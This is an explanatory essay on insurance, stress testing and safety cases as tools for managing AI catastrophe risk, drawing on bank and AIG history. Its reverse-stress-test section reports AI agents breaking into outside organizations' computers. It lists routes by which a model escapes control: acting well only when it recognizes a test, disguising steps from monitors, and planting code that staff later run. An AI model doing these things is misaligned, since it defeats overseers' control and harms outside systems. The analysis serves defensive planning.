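Leung and colleagues found that more than half of the positions insurers had taken on particular threats were offers of cover. This is an upper limit, because they counted a threat as covered if a product's marketing named it. What insurers cover also bears little relation to what has gone wrong. A companion study compared the policies with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no reported case of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem. Drift cover may still be useful, because companies may not report a problem that nobody outside would notice.

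None of these policies comes close to covering a catastrophe. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. A $50 million policy would pay 0.25% of a $20 billion loss.

### One model behind thousands of policies

A few developers supply the models that most businesses use, often through other vendors' software. If an update makes one of those models answer a certain kind of question wrongly, every company that relies on it for such questions may suffer a loss at the same time.

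Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million because of AI. In the first case, the losses are independent. In the second, each company has a 0.9% chance of an independent loss, and there is a 0.1% chance that a model they all use fails and causes all 1,000 companies to lose $10 million at once.

| | Independent losses | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
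| Average yearly claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| 99.5% value-at-risk | $190 million | $180 million |
| 99% expected shortfall | $190 million | $1.2 billion |
| Claims if the shared model fails | – | $10 billion |

A capital rule based on the 99.5% value-at-risk would treat the second insurer as slightly safer, because the shared failure is too rare to affect that figure. Selling more policies would help the first insurer by making its total claims more predictable relative to its premiums, but would only increase the second insurer's loss when the model fails.

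A hurricane can damage many insured houses at once, but insurers know where their customers' houses are and can limit how many they cover on one stretch of coast. To limit AI losses in the same way, an insurer would have to know which models each customer depends on, including those hidden in other companies' products. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large AI loss at one company but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from one AI provider's mistake.

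The closest precedents come from ordinary software, and their losses were smaller than the $10 billion in the example. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Estimates of the insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports showed no substantial rise in cyber premiums afterwards. An AI model that gives subtly wrong answers might do more damage than a crash, because its users might not notice for months.

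Leung and colleagues found no product that covers the combined losses from a shared model's failure. They expect private remedies to come first. Developers already promise to cover some customers' legal costs, mainly in copyright disputes, and a business can keep a second developer's model as a backup. Later, companies in one industry might form their own insurer.

Catastrophe bonds would take longer because investors and insurers would have to agree on a trigger, and an obvious one, such as the number of hours a model is offline, may not track the losses. Insurers are more likely to cap what they will pay for any one provider's failure. Such a cap would protect the insurer, but its customers would lose most of their cover when a failure affects them all at once.

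### Dark Speculation

Insurers cannot price a disaster that nobody has thought of, so Carpenter and colleagues want a steady supply of written scenarios. Their paper, *Dark Speculation*, also contains a mathematical model of what writing them would add.

In the model, catastrophes occur at random, on average λ times a year, and each causes a loss of random size with mean ξ. This is a compound Poisson process, which Cramér and Lundberg used to describe ordinary insurance claims. Carpenter and colleagues place it within a broader class called Lévy processes, which can also include a steady trend and small continuous fluctuations, representing the everyday costs of AI. A theorem allows the sudden losses to be separated from the rest, so the exercise can focus on catastrophes, whose average yearly loss is λ × ξ.

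The model sorts catastrophes into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Each round of the exercise moves one event from the first group to the second:

1. The agency writes a scenario as a chain of steps, with named actors and places.
2. Underwriters, who had no part in writing it, estimate λ and ξ.
3. The agency adds the result to the estimated cost of the kinds of events that have already happened.
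4. It publishes the scenario and the new total, then starts another.

Suppose past AI accidents have cost an average of $20 million a year. The agency describes a possible $10 billion disaster, and the underwriters give it a one-in-200 chance per year. This adds $50 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $70 million. An analyst who looks mainly at past accidents might have had only a 20% chance of thinking of this disaster, and so would leave out an average of $40 million a year (80% of the $50 million). The analyst would also underestimate how much losses vary, because this scenario alone has a standard deviation of about $700 million a year.

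That result follows almost directly from the model's assumption that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If the true chance of the disaster were one in 10,000, its average cost would be $1 million a year, so the analyst who ignored it would be wrong by $1 million and the agency by $49 million. Dark Speculation therefore improves the estimate only if the underwriters are reasonably good at judging events that have never happened.

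Carpenter and colleagues recognize that frightening stories could inflate the estimates, so they keep the writers and the underwriters apart. A writer has to make a disaster believable and may come to believe in it, but an underwriter can read the same story and put its probability close to zero. This works only if the underwriters lower their estimated frequency fast enough as the imagined losses grow. If they share the writers' fears, the exercise could lead a regulator to ban something fairly safe. This is most likely in the early rounds, when a single scenario has a large effect on the total.

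Each scenario should also include a step at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In the example of a nerve agent attack on the New York subway, the AI company could have noticed a user asking for poisons that are easy to make, and the police could then have checked laboratories for the ingredients. Identifying these steps may be the most useful part of the exercise, because it doesn't depend on getting the probability right.

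The model also assumes that disasters arrive independently, but one newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row, and a power failure could disrupt transport and then banks. An AI system working against its developers could read the published scenarios and choose a plan that nobody had described. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to check and improve them. Nobody has yet tried the full procedure on AI.

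The COVID-19 pandemic offers some indirect support for the idea. Trout reports that life insurers, which had included pandemics in their models, came through it fairly well, while property insurers, which had not realized how exposed they were, lost heavily. But life insurers also had records of earlier epidemics, so their success is better evidence for considering a disaster in advance than for imagining an entirely new one.

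### Judgment-proof developers

Trout makes the fullest case that insurance might also make AI disasters less likely. He argues that developers have too little reason to prevent catastrophes, that insurers can make their customers safer even though insurance tends to make people careless, and that only a narrow legal requirement to buy cover would achieve this for AI. He works for AIUC, which sells the $50 million policy and could gain if more developers had to buy insurance. He says the company did not fund the research.

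A company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause is judgment-proof. Suppose a developer has assets of $5 billion and a 1% chance per year of causing $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $200 million a year, but the owners can lose only their $5 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million a year. A safety measure that removes the danger for $80 million a year would be worth its cost to society but not to the owners.

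If the law made the developer buy a $20 billion policy, an insurer pricing at the expected loss would charge $200 million a year without the safety measure and almost nothing with it. The developer would save $120 million a year by adopting the measure, even after paying for it. The developer would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because most of the benefit goes to the victims. Trout cites research by economist Judson Boomhower on drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce harm in practice.

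He estimated how many AI developers are judgment-proof by asking which of them a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt. He chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, while many start-ups could not. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors.

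His figures date from 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). A $20 billion bill is therefore less likely to bankrupt Anthropic now, although the disaster that caused it might also drive away customers and investors.

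Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that being judgment-proof is not the main reason developers take too little care. He puts more weight on competition, which encourages developers to reduce made-up answers because doing so wins customers. It gives them less reason to work on preventing a disaster that may never happen, since that work doesn't attract customers and rivals can copy the research for free. A serious accident at one developer could also damage the whole industry's reputation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station did for nuclear energy, but each developer would bear only part of that damage. Founders may also be overconfident, as in many young industries.

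### What an insurer can do

Insurance can make a developer less careful. In the example above, suppose the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted the safety measure, so it charges $200 million either way. The developer would then gain nothing from the measure, whereas without insurance it would at least risk losing its own $5 billion. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurers have several ways to limit the risk that customers take less care once they are insured. They can leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer's safety practices, refuse cover unless the customer meets certain standards, or reject a claim if the customer broke the terms. They also sometimes pay for research. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that crash-tests vehicles and publishes the ratings, which millions of individual drivers could not easily have organized.

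An insurer in a competitive market has less reason to fund safety research than a sole insurer would, because a rival that didn't pay for the research can offer the same customers a lower premium. Trout therefore wants a single specialist insurer for AI catastrophes. He also favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was not negligent. Under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer covering every developer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

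### A narrow mandate and the nuclear precedent

His proposal would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for a short list of catastrophes, and the insurer could not exclude biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure. Developers could not meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries, which would have little reason to challenge their owners.

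Trout expects a broader requirement to achieve much less. If thousands of companies had to buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI harm, insurers would spread their attention thinly and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed it.

Ordinary insurers probably would not supply the cover he wants. The insurers he spoke to might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects the market to fail beyond about $500 million. He therefore suggests that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers that returns its surplus to them. If developers refuse, the government could require insurers to provide the cover jointly. A mutual could also borrow engineers from its members, who have most of the relevant expertise.

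The American nuclear industry has both an insurance pool and a mutual. No single insurer wanted to cover a reactor accident, so insurers formed the pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Power companies later created the mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up the liability system. Each site now buys about $500 million of cover from the pool. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining losses.

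This system gives each operator a financial reason to care about the others' safety. The cap weakens this incentive because neither the operator nor the insurers pay for damage above it. Trout thinks a high enough cap does little harm, since a company that fears a $16 billion loss probably takes much the same precautions as one that fears a $50 billion loss.

The nuclear system would be hard to copy for AI because there are few developers. If five developers each contributed the same $160 million, they would raise only $800 million. To reach $16 billion, each would have to promise about $3.2 billion, which the largest could afford. Reactor accident risks are also better understood than those of a new AI model. Federal inspectors license and monitor every reactor, so we cannot tell from the industry's safety record what insurance would achieve without that oversight.

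### The warning from cyber insurance

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz doubt that insurers often make their customers safer. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), as Trout presents it, they point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, or helped customers avoid legal responsibility without reducing the harm.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff applied the argument to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), using cyber insurance as their main evidence. Cyber insurers have struggled to judge how secure a particular company is, so they base premiums largely on things they can easily check, such as size and industry. Two similar AI developers, one careful and one reckless, could therefore pay the same premium, as in the earlier example, where the developer had no reason to buy the safety measure.

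Trout accepts that pricing AI risk will be difficult but argues that insurers can demand specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login. Trout adds that even a crude premium makes a developer pay more as it expands, which might slow a race that is moving too fast. A government agency would also lack the expertise, Trout argues, because most of it is inside the AI companies.

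He adds that cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017 NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes mostly to the pandemic.

This record is weak evidence that insurance makes customers safer. Insurers can make money from careless customers if premiums cover claims. Cyber insurers also protect themselves by limiting or excluding coverage for catastrophic losses. Trout acknowledges that accurate totals are little evidence that insurers can tell safe customers from unsafe ones. His better argument is that a specialist insurer with billions at stake in a handful of developers could afford to study each one closely, while a cyber insurer with thousands of small customers cannot.

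### A public backstop

Some AI losses would be too large for any private arrangement to pay. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital, which also has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. Trout therefore suggests that the government could openly act as insurer of last resort for AI disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Leung and colleagues also consider a public backstop like the one for terrorism. Of the six arrangements they compare for failures of shared models, the backstop could bear the largest losses but would also weaken care the most.

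Suppose a developer has a $2 billion policy and the government covers all losses above that for free. A new safeguard would turn a $100 billion disaster into a $2 billion one. The developer and its insurer would pay the same either way, so neither would gain financially from buying the safeguard. Even without a formal promise, a developer may take less care if it expects the government to step in.

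The government could charge for the cover. If the chance of the $100 billion disaster were one in 1,000 per year, a fair premium for the $98 billion above the private policy would be $98 million a year. Trout compares such a premium to a tax on the danger a developer creates, and suggests spending the money on safety. But the premium would encourage care only if it fell when the developer became safer, so officials would face the same pricing problem as cyber insurers, with even less data. Trout mentions prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, as a possible source of prices, but says they need much more work.

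Leung and colleagues would make developers or their insurers bear a first share of any loss, as the terrorism programme does. They expect a public backstop to come last of the six arrangements, because no AI failure has yet forced a government to act as the 2001 attacks did.

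## Stress tests, reverse stress tests and own risk assessments

A firm can prepare for a disaster without estimating how likely it is. In a stress test, someone chooses a bad scenario and calculates what it would do to the firm. In a reverse stress test, the firm starts from its own failure and works back to the events that would cause it. In an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA), an insurer reviews all its risks, including those the official capital formula leaves out.

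Suppose a mortgage bank has capital of 50 and loses 1 for every percentage point that house prices fall. A stress test with a 30% fall would leave it with 20. In a reverse stress test, its managers might find that a 50% fall would make it insolvent, but also that a 10% fall could close it if the investors who lend it money each month became worried and stopped. An insurer doing an ORSA might notice that it relies on one supplier's software to pay all its claims. The Solvency II formula would not reveal this, because its capital charge for operational failures depends mainly on the insurer's size.

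### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors did not know which large American banks could survive the recession, so the Federal Reserve and two other agencies tested the 19 largest at the same time. These firms held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, and more than 150 examiners, economists, accountants and other specialists took part in the tests, according to Fed chairman Ben Bernanke's *Statement regarding the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009).

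*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes the method and results. The supervisors wrote two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one that followed economists' forecasts and a "more adverse" one with a deeper recession. Each bank estimated its own losses, but the supervisors supplied a range of loss rates for each type of loan. In the more adverse scenario, the range was 21% to 28% for subprime mortgages and 18% to 20% for credit cards. A bank that wanted to use a rate below the range had to provide evidence, and the supervisors checked its estimates against their own.

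In the 2009 stress test of the largest US banks, supervisors estimated that the banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years in the more adverse scenario, more than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920, including the Depression.

| All 19 banks, more adverse scenario | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Estimated losses on loans, securities and trading | 599 |
| Part already written off when banks bought other banks | −64 |
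| Revenue, after changes in loan reserves | −363 |
| Left for capital to absorb | 172 |

The banks had $837 billion of Tier 1 capital, the regulators' main measure, of which $413 billion was common equity, or shareholders' money. Subtracting $172 billion from each, and ignoring taxes and dividends, leaves Tier 1 capital at about 8.5% of risk-weighted assets and common equity at about 3.1%. The supervisors wanted at least 6% Tier 1 capital and 4% common equity at the end of 2010, so the banks had enough Tier 1 capital but too little common equity.

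One bank's surplus cannot cover another's shortfall. Ten of the banks needed another $185 billion in total, measured from the end of 2008. By May 2009 they had covered $110 billion of this by selling businesses, converting other capital into common equity and earning more than expected. They had six months to find the remaining $75 billion, and by November they had added over $77 billion (Dallas Fed, 2009).

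### Whether it restored confidence

Supervisors normally keep the results of bank examinations secret. They published these stress test results, bank by bank, because they hoped clear information would calm investors. Announcing that a bank was short of capital could have started a run, but the Treasury had offered to provide the capital if private investors would not.

The Federal Reserve credits the test with raising public confidence, though it ran the test and has an interest in its reputation. Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, economists at the New York Fed, studied share prices around the announcement. They found that investors had mostly worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and that shares fell further at banks with larger gaps than expected. The test gave investors new information, but it is harder to show that the test ended the panic. Bank shares had been rising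 since early March, two months before the results, and the government already held $216 billion of preferred shares in the 19 banks.

The scenario was also less extreme than it seemed. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Actual unemployment was higher than assumed in 2009, at 9.3%, and lower than assumed in 2010.

European regulators had less success. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed only seven, with a total shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the cost of rescuing its banks forced the country to ask for international loans. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed the next test in July 2011 and needed a rescue that October. Publishing the results of a lenient test can make investors trust later tests less.

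The Americans have repeated their test every year. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) covers 32 banks in a scenario with 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in house prices and a 58% fall in share prices. The banks would lose $708 billion, and their common equity would fall from 12.8% of risk-weighted assets to 11.2%, above the 4.5% minimum. Interest rates fall in the scenario, whereas Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rates rose.

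### Publishing the models

Stress test results now affect how much capital each bank must hold. A bank needs a buffer of at least 2.5% on top of the 4.5% minimum, and a larger one if it does badly in the test. The Fed published each year's scenario in advance but not the full details of the models it used to calculate losses. In December 2024 banking and business groups sued the Fed, arguing that it was setting capital requirements and therefore had to let the public comment on how it did so.

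In October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish its models and to invite comments every year on its scenarios and on any major change to the models. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *U.S. Federal Reserve Requests Comment On Proposal To Enhance The Transparency* (2025), the Fed would publish a draft scenario by 15 October and finalize it by the following February, using the banks' balance sheets as of 30 September.

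Banks have good reason to object to secret stress test models. If a model overstates a bank's losses by 1% of its $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, the bank must hold another $5 billion of capital, and it cannot find the error because it sees only the result. In a speech reproduced by Mondo Visione, Fed governor Michelle Bowman said that a bank persuaded the Fed to change its buffer in 2024, the first time such a request had succeeded. She also objected that results jumped from year to year for reasons banks could not predict, and that banks learned their new requirements in June and had to meet them by October. Another governor, Stephen Miran, argued that outsiders had never had a chance to test the models properly, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

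Michael Barr voted against the proposal. His *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten objections. The most important is that banks will buy assets whose risk the models underestimate. Suppose a model predicts an 8% loss on two kinds of business loan, while a bank's own records suggest 5% on one and 12% on the other, which pays more interest. The bank moves $50 billion from the safer kind to the riskier one. The test still shows a $4 billion loss on that money, but the loss the bank privately expects rises from $2.5 billion to $6 billion. If other banks make the same move, they all end up with the same kind of risky loan.

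A bank could not rearrange its balance sheet after seeing the scenario, because the 30 September date comes before the scenario is released. But it could prepare using the previous year's models, which would probably still apply. The Fed also proposed tighter limits on how it designs scenarios, which would make them easier to guess.

Barr also expects banks to challenge only the assumptions that raise their requirements, so the models would become more lenient over time. Changes to three of the models would have raised the banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a change to its revenue model to offset most of this, but Barr doubted the offset would last. He also pointed out that the Fed cannot take back a model it has published.

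An older test supports his worry that public models will become outdated. Before 2008 a separate regulator stress-tested Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which guarantee much of American mortgage lending, using a model written into published regulations. The economists Frame, Gerardi and Willen found that the regulator did not update the model's estimates as lending changed and used a house-price scenario that was too mild. Both companies passed the test and then needed about $190 billion from the government. Publication alone did not cause this, since a regulator can also neglect a secret model or choose a mild scenario.

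The Fed adopted the changes in September 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report, adds that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks each year, and the worse result will count. From 2028 the Fed will also average each bank's last two results. It expects averaging to halve the yearly swings in requirements without much effect on the total. Barr dissented again. The banking groups dropped their lawsuit in December (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

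The same trade-off is sharper in tests of AI models. A bank that knows a test in advance still has to change its loans to do well, while a developer can train a model directly on the questions. But if the questions stay secret, the developer cannot show that some of them are faulty. An evaluator could publish its method and last year's questions and keep the current ones secret, though it would have to write new questions of similar difficulty each year.

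### The British reverse stress test

Before the crisis, banks ran their own stress tests, and UBS rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. According to a 2009 speech by Andrew Haldane, one banker told officials that staff had no reason to show managers a truly severe scenario. In such a scenario, the banker explained, staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway.

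In a reverse stress test, a firm must identify events that would make its business plan unviable and judge how likely they are, which prevents it from choosing a scenario that it can survive. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, made these tests compulsory for many banks, insurers and investment firms from December 2010. If the risk of business failure is unacceptably high by the firm's own standards, the firm must act to reduce it.

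Under the rule, a firm's plan becomes unviable once customers, lenders or investors will no longer deal with the firm, even if it is still solvent. Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, failed in this way in 2007. It depended on selling mortgages and borrowing from other financial firms, and when those markets froze it had to ask the Bank of England for help, although the authorities considered it solvent. A stress test of its mortgages would not have revealed the problem, because few of its borrowers had defaulted.

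In a reverse stress test, a firm can choose a cause of failure so unlikely that it seems to have nothing to fix. If the managers of a mortgage bank conclude that only a 50% fall in house prices could make the bank fail, they can call this very unlikely and end the exercise. The supervisor then has to point out that lenders might withdraw their funding after a 10% fall.

### The insurer's own assessment

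Solvency II requires every insurer to carry out an own risk and solvency assessment (ORSA) regularly, and again without delay if its risks change significantly. The insurer must assess how much capital it needs given its own business and risk limits, whether it will keep meeting the legal requirements, and how far its risks differ from the assumptions behind the official capital calculation.

The standard formula, for example, has no charge for the risk that investors lose faith in a European government's bonds. Suppose an insurer holds bonds worth 1,000 from one such government, and their price falls by 16% because investors doubt that it will repay. The insurer loses 160, for which the formula required no capital. An insurer that assesses its risks honestly would include this loss in its ORSA.

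Under the directive, an ORSA does not set a capital requirement. But if a supervisor learns that the formula badly understates an insurer's risk, it can order the insurer to hold more capital. An insurer therefore has some reason not to be too frank in its ORSA.

US state regulators agreed on a model law in 2012, and the states then enacted it. It applies to insurers that collect at least $500 million a year in premiums or belong to a group that collects at least $1 billion. Each year the insurer or its group sends its main state regulator a report on how it manages risk, how large its main risks are in normal and stressed conditions, and whether it has enough capital for its plans. The law sets no pass mark and keeps the report confidential.

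### How firms carry them out

EIOPA reviewed insurers' first ORSAs under Solvency II in 2017. It found progress but wanted boards to be more involved and insurers to use better stress scenarios. Some insurers had mainly assessed risks already in the standard formula, although an ORSA is meant to look beyond it.

Researchers can't easily measure how much of an ORSA or a reverse stress test is boilerplate, because these documents are confidential. Oil companies' disaster plans, which are public, show how much boilerplate such documents can contain. After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, members of Congress compared five companies' plans for a spill in the Gulf of Mexico and found that they were almost identical and that several included promises to protect walruses, which do not live there.

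A firm can meet the formal requirement with little effort by copying another firm's text, while a firm that describes its real weaknesses may attract extra supervision. Supervisors can make copying harder by requiring specific answers, such as which lender would withdraw first, how much it has lent and how many days the firm could last without that money. They can also compare reports from similar firms, which outsiders cannot do when the reports are secret.

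### A reverse stress test for an AI developer

A reverse stress test for an AI developer needs an end state other than the developer's own failure, because a developer could seriously harm others and stay in business. One such end state could be that an internal model, used only by the developer's staff, breaks into another organization's computers without permission, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already covers some internal models that pose a risk of getting around oversight.

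Four conditions must all hold for this to happen.

| Condition | Safeguard that could break it | How the safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model tries to break in | Training, and tasks that do not reward cheating | The model behaves well only when it recognizes a test |
| It can reach the outside computer | A network with no route to the internet | Someone sets up the network wrongly, or the model finds a flaw in it |
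| It can find and use a weakness there | Withholding hacking tools, and less training in hacking | The model's skills improve after the last test |
| Nobody stops it in time | Automatic monitoring and staff who can shut it down | The monitor misses disguised steps, or the staff react too slowly |

Suppose the developer runs 100,000 agents a year and one in 1,000 tries to break into something, or 100 a year. If 2% of these reach the internet, half of those find a weakness, and the monitor stops nine in ten of the attempts that do, the developer should expect 0.1 break-ins a year, or one every ten years on average.

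The estimate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If an engineer connects the test network to the internet by mistake, all 100 attempts escape the network and the expected number rises to five a year. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests. Agents clever enough to escape the network may also be better at hiding from the monitor. If the monitor stops only half of them, the expected number is 0.5 a year, even with the network set up correctly. LTCM made a similar mistake when it assumed that its trades would not all lose money together.

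These numbers are invented, and a real developer could not estimate most of them well. The list of conditions is still useful because the developer can try to make each safeguard fail. A team could try to escape the isolated network, or stage a break-in at 3 a.m. and time the response. If staff take twenty minutes to shut an agent down and a break-in takes five, the fourth condition holds even when the monitor catches everything.

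The developer should then look for routes that bypass the safeguards. For example, the model could write a program that an employee later runs on a computer with internet access. Isolating the model's network would not prevent this, but a careful review of the code might.

### Safety cases

A developer can also write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer makes a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Other industries with dangerous equipment already use safety cases.

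For the break-in, the main claim might be that staff can use the model internally without an unacceptable risk to outside computers. The developer must then show that every route to a break-in has at least one necessary condition that fails. Tests of the isolated network support the claim for agents working inside it, but not for programs that employees run elsewhere. Strong evidence about one route cannot make up for missing another, and a reverse stress test is a way to search for missed routes.

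A safety case can go wrong when the people preparing it assume the system is safe. In 2006 a British air force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe, because it had flown for decades. They had missed the danger from fuel leaking near a hot pipe. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" instead. An AI developer could guard against the same mistake by having a separate team do the reverse stress test first and requiring the safety case to address every route to failure that team finds.

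Publishing the safety case would let outsiders look for more routes to failure, but it would also show attackers which safeguards to defeat, and a model could learn about its own monitoring from it. The developer could publish the main argument and show the details only to an outside evaluator, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to justify developing a model, including training it, as well as deploying it. This matters for models used inside the company, which can act on outside systems before any customer uses them. But the developer has to make its case for training before the finished model exists. Suppose it argues, based on tests from the first week of a three-month training run, that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. The model might acquire that ability in the second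 month. The developer would therefore have to repeat the tests every week or two, just as an insurer must redo its ORSA when its risks change, and commit in advance to stop the run if the model breaks in.

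## AIG, shadow banking and risk outside the rules

Capital requirements, stress tests and risk assessments apply only to the firms and activities that the law covers. The line between what the rules cover and what they leave out is called the regulatory perimeter.

Capital rules give lenders a reason to move their lending outside the rules. Suppose a bank's shareholders want a return of 10% a year and its depositors accept 3%. If the bank must fund £8 of every £100 loan with shareholders' money, the requirement costs it 56p a year per loan. A lender outside the rules that can borrow everything at 3% could charge that much less for the same loan. At a 15% requirement the gap would be £1.05, so a stricter rule makes lending outside the rules more profitable. Economists call it regulatory arbitrage when a firm lowers its capital requirement this way without lowering its risk.

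### The same loans on and off a bank's books

Before 2007, a bank could set up a conduit, a shell company with no staff and almost no capital. The conduit bought loans from the bank and paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on the loans. Money market funds bought the paper because the bank had promised to pay if the conduit could not sell new paper when the old paper fell due.

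Bank regulators treated this promise as a guard against a temporary shortage of cash, partly because it excluded loans already in default. Under Basel I, a commitment of this kind that lasted less than a year needed no capital. The United States began to charge a tenth of the normal amount in 2004. For loans of £1,000 million to companies, the rules gave:

| Where the loans are | Capital the bank needs |
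|---|---|
| On its own books | £80 million |
| In a conduit, with a full guarantee against losses | £80 million |
| In a conduit, with the short-term promise | none, or £8 million under the American rule |

The short-term promise protected investors almost as well as the full guarantee. Loans take months to default, while the paper often fell due within weeks, so investors could usually get out first. If investors doubted the loans and stopped buying the paper when the loans were worth £950 million, the bank would still pay them the full £1,000 million. It would lose £50 million, the same as if it had kept the loans, but it would hold at most £8 million of capital against them.

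Investors did stop buying in August 2007. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, count $1.3 trillion of assets that commercial banks had put into conduits. Banks with less capital made more use of guarantees that cut their capital requirements. Acharya and colleagues found that the banks, rather than outside investors, bore most of the losses. Consistent with this, the shares of banks with more exposure to conduits did worse at the start of the crisis. Those banks might have been riskier for other reasons, but investors in the conduits' commercial paper also charged more and bought less when the sponsoring bank was risky or its guarantee weak, evidently because they saw the bank as the real borrower.

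Shadow banking used short-term funding to make loans, as banks do, but operated outside bank rules. It had no deposit insurance to keep investors calm, so it could suffer runs.

### How AIG sold protection

American International Group (AIG) was the fifth-largest insurer in the world in 2007. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller collects a regular fee and pays the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. An insurer that guarantees a bond has to set aside reserves and hold capital against possible losses. AIG Financial Products did not have to, because it was not an insurance company and its swaps were legally derivatives.

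Many of its customers were European banks that wanted lower capital requirements. Habayeb explained in a memo on these deals that a bank had to hold capital against a whole loan portfolio even where the risk of loss was remote. The bank could reduce the requirement by buying protection from a regulated institution such as Banque AIG, the group's French bank, because claims on banks had a lower risk weight. For example, a bank with €1,000 million of company loans might buy protection against all losses beyond the first €100 million. The protected €900 million needed €72 million of capital before the deal and €14.4 million after it. If AIG charged 0.1% a year, the bank paid €900,000 a year to free €57.6 million of capital.

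AIG would lose money on such a swap only if defaults were very high. It sold similar protection on mortgage CDOs like those that UBS held. An insurer pays after a loss, but under these contracts AIG also had to hand over collateral if the protected securities fell in price or if rating agencies downgraded AIG itself. If a CDO worth $100 million fell to $70 million, the buyer could ask for about $30 million in cash, even if nobody had defaulted.

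### September 2008

The price of mortgage securities kept falling, and by early September 2008 AIG had paid out billions in collateral. *September 2008*, a chapter in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official US report, describes how AIG was losing its other sources of cash at the same time. Investors would no longer buy its short-term debt, and some banks refused to lend to it even against collateral.

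AIG owned more than $1 trillion of assets, but most of the cash belonged to its insurance companies. State regulators restricted the transfer of that cash to the parent because it protected policyholders. On 15 September the three big rating agencies downgraded AIG, which triggered demands for another $14 billion to $15 billion, according to press estimates from the time.

AIG's insurance companies lent out their bonds for cash, and AIG invested much of that cash in mortgage securities. If it received $100 for a bond and the investment fell to $70, it was $30 short when the borrower returned the bond and wanted the money back. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* names this lending and the swaps as the two main sources of AIG's exceptional losses. State regulators were responsible for the insurers that supplied the bonds, and had been working with AIG to reduce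 the risk. AIG's collapse therefore did not come only from the part of the group outside insurance rules.

On 14 September a New York Fed official warned colleagues that AIG's failure would raise European banks' capital requirements, because the banks would lose the protection they had bought from it. Two days later the Federal Reserve announced a loan to AIG of up to $85 billion. Several more rounds of support followed.

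| Public support for AIG | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Largest amount committed specifically to AIG | 182.3 |
| Largest amount actually paid out (April 2009) | 141.8 |
| Cash gain to the government by the end | 23.1 |

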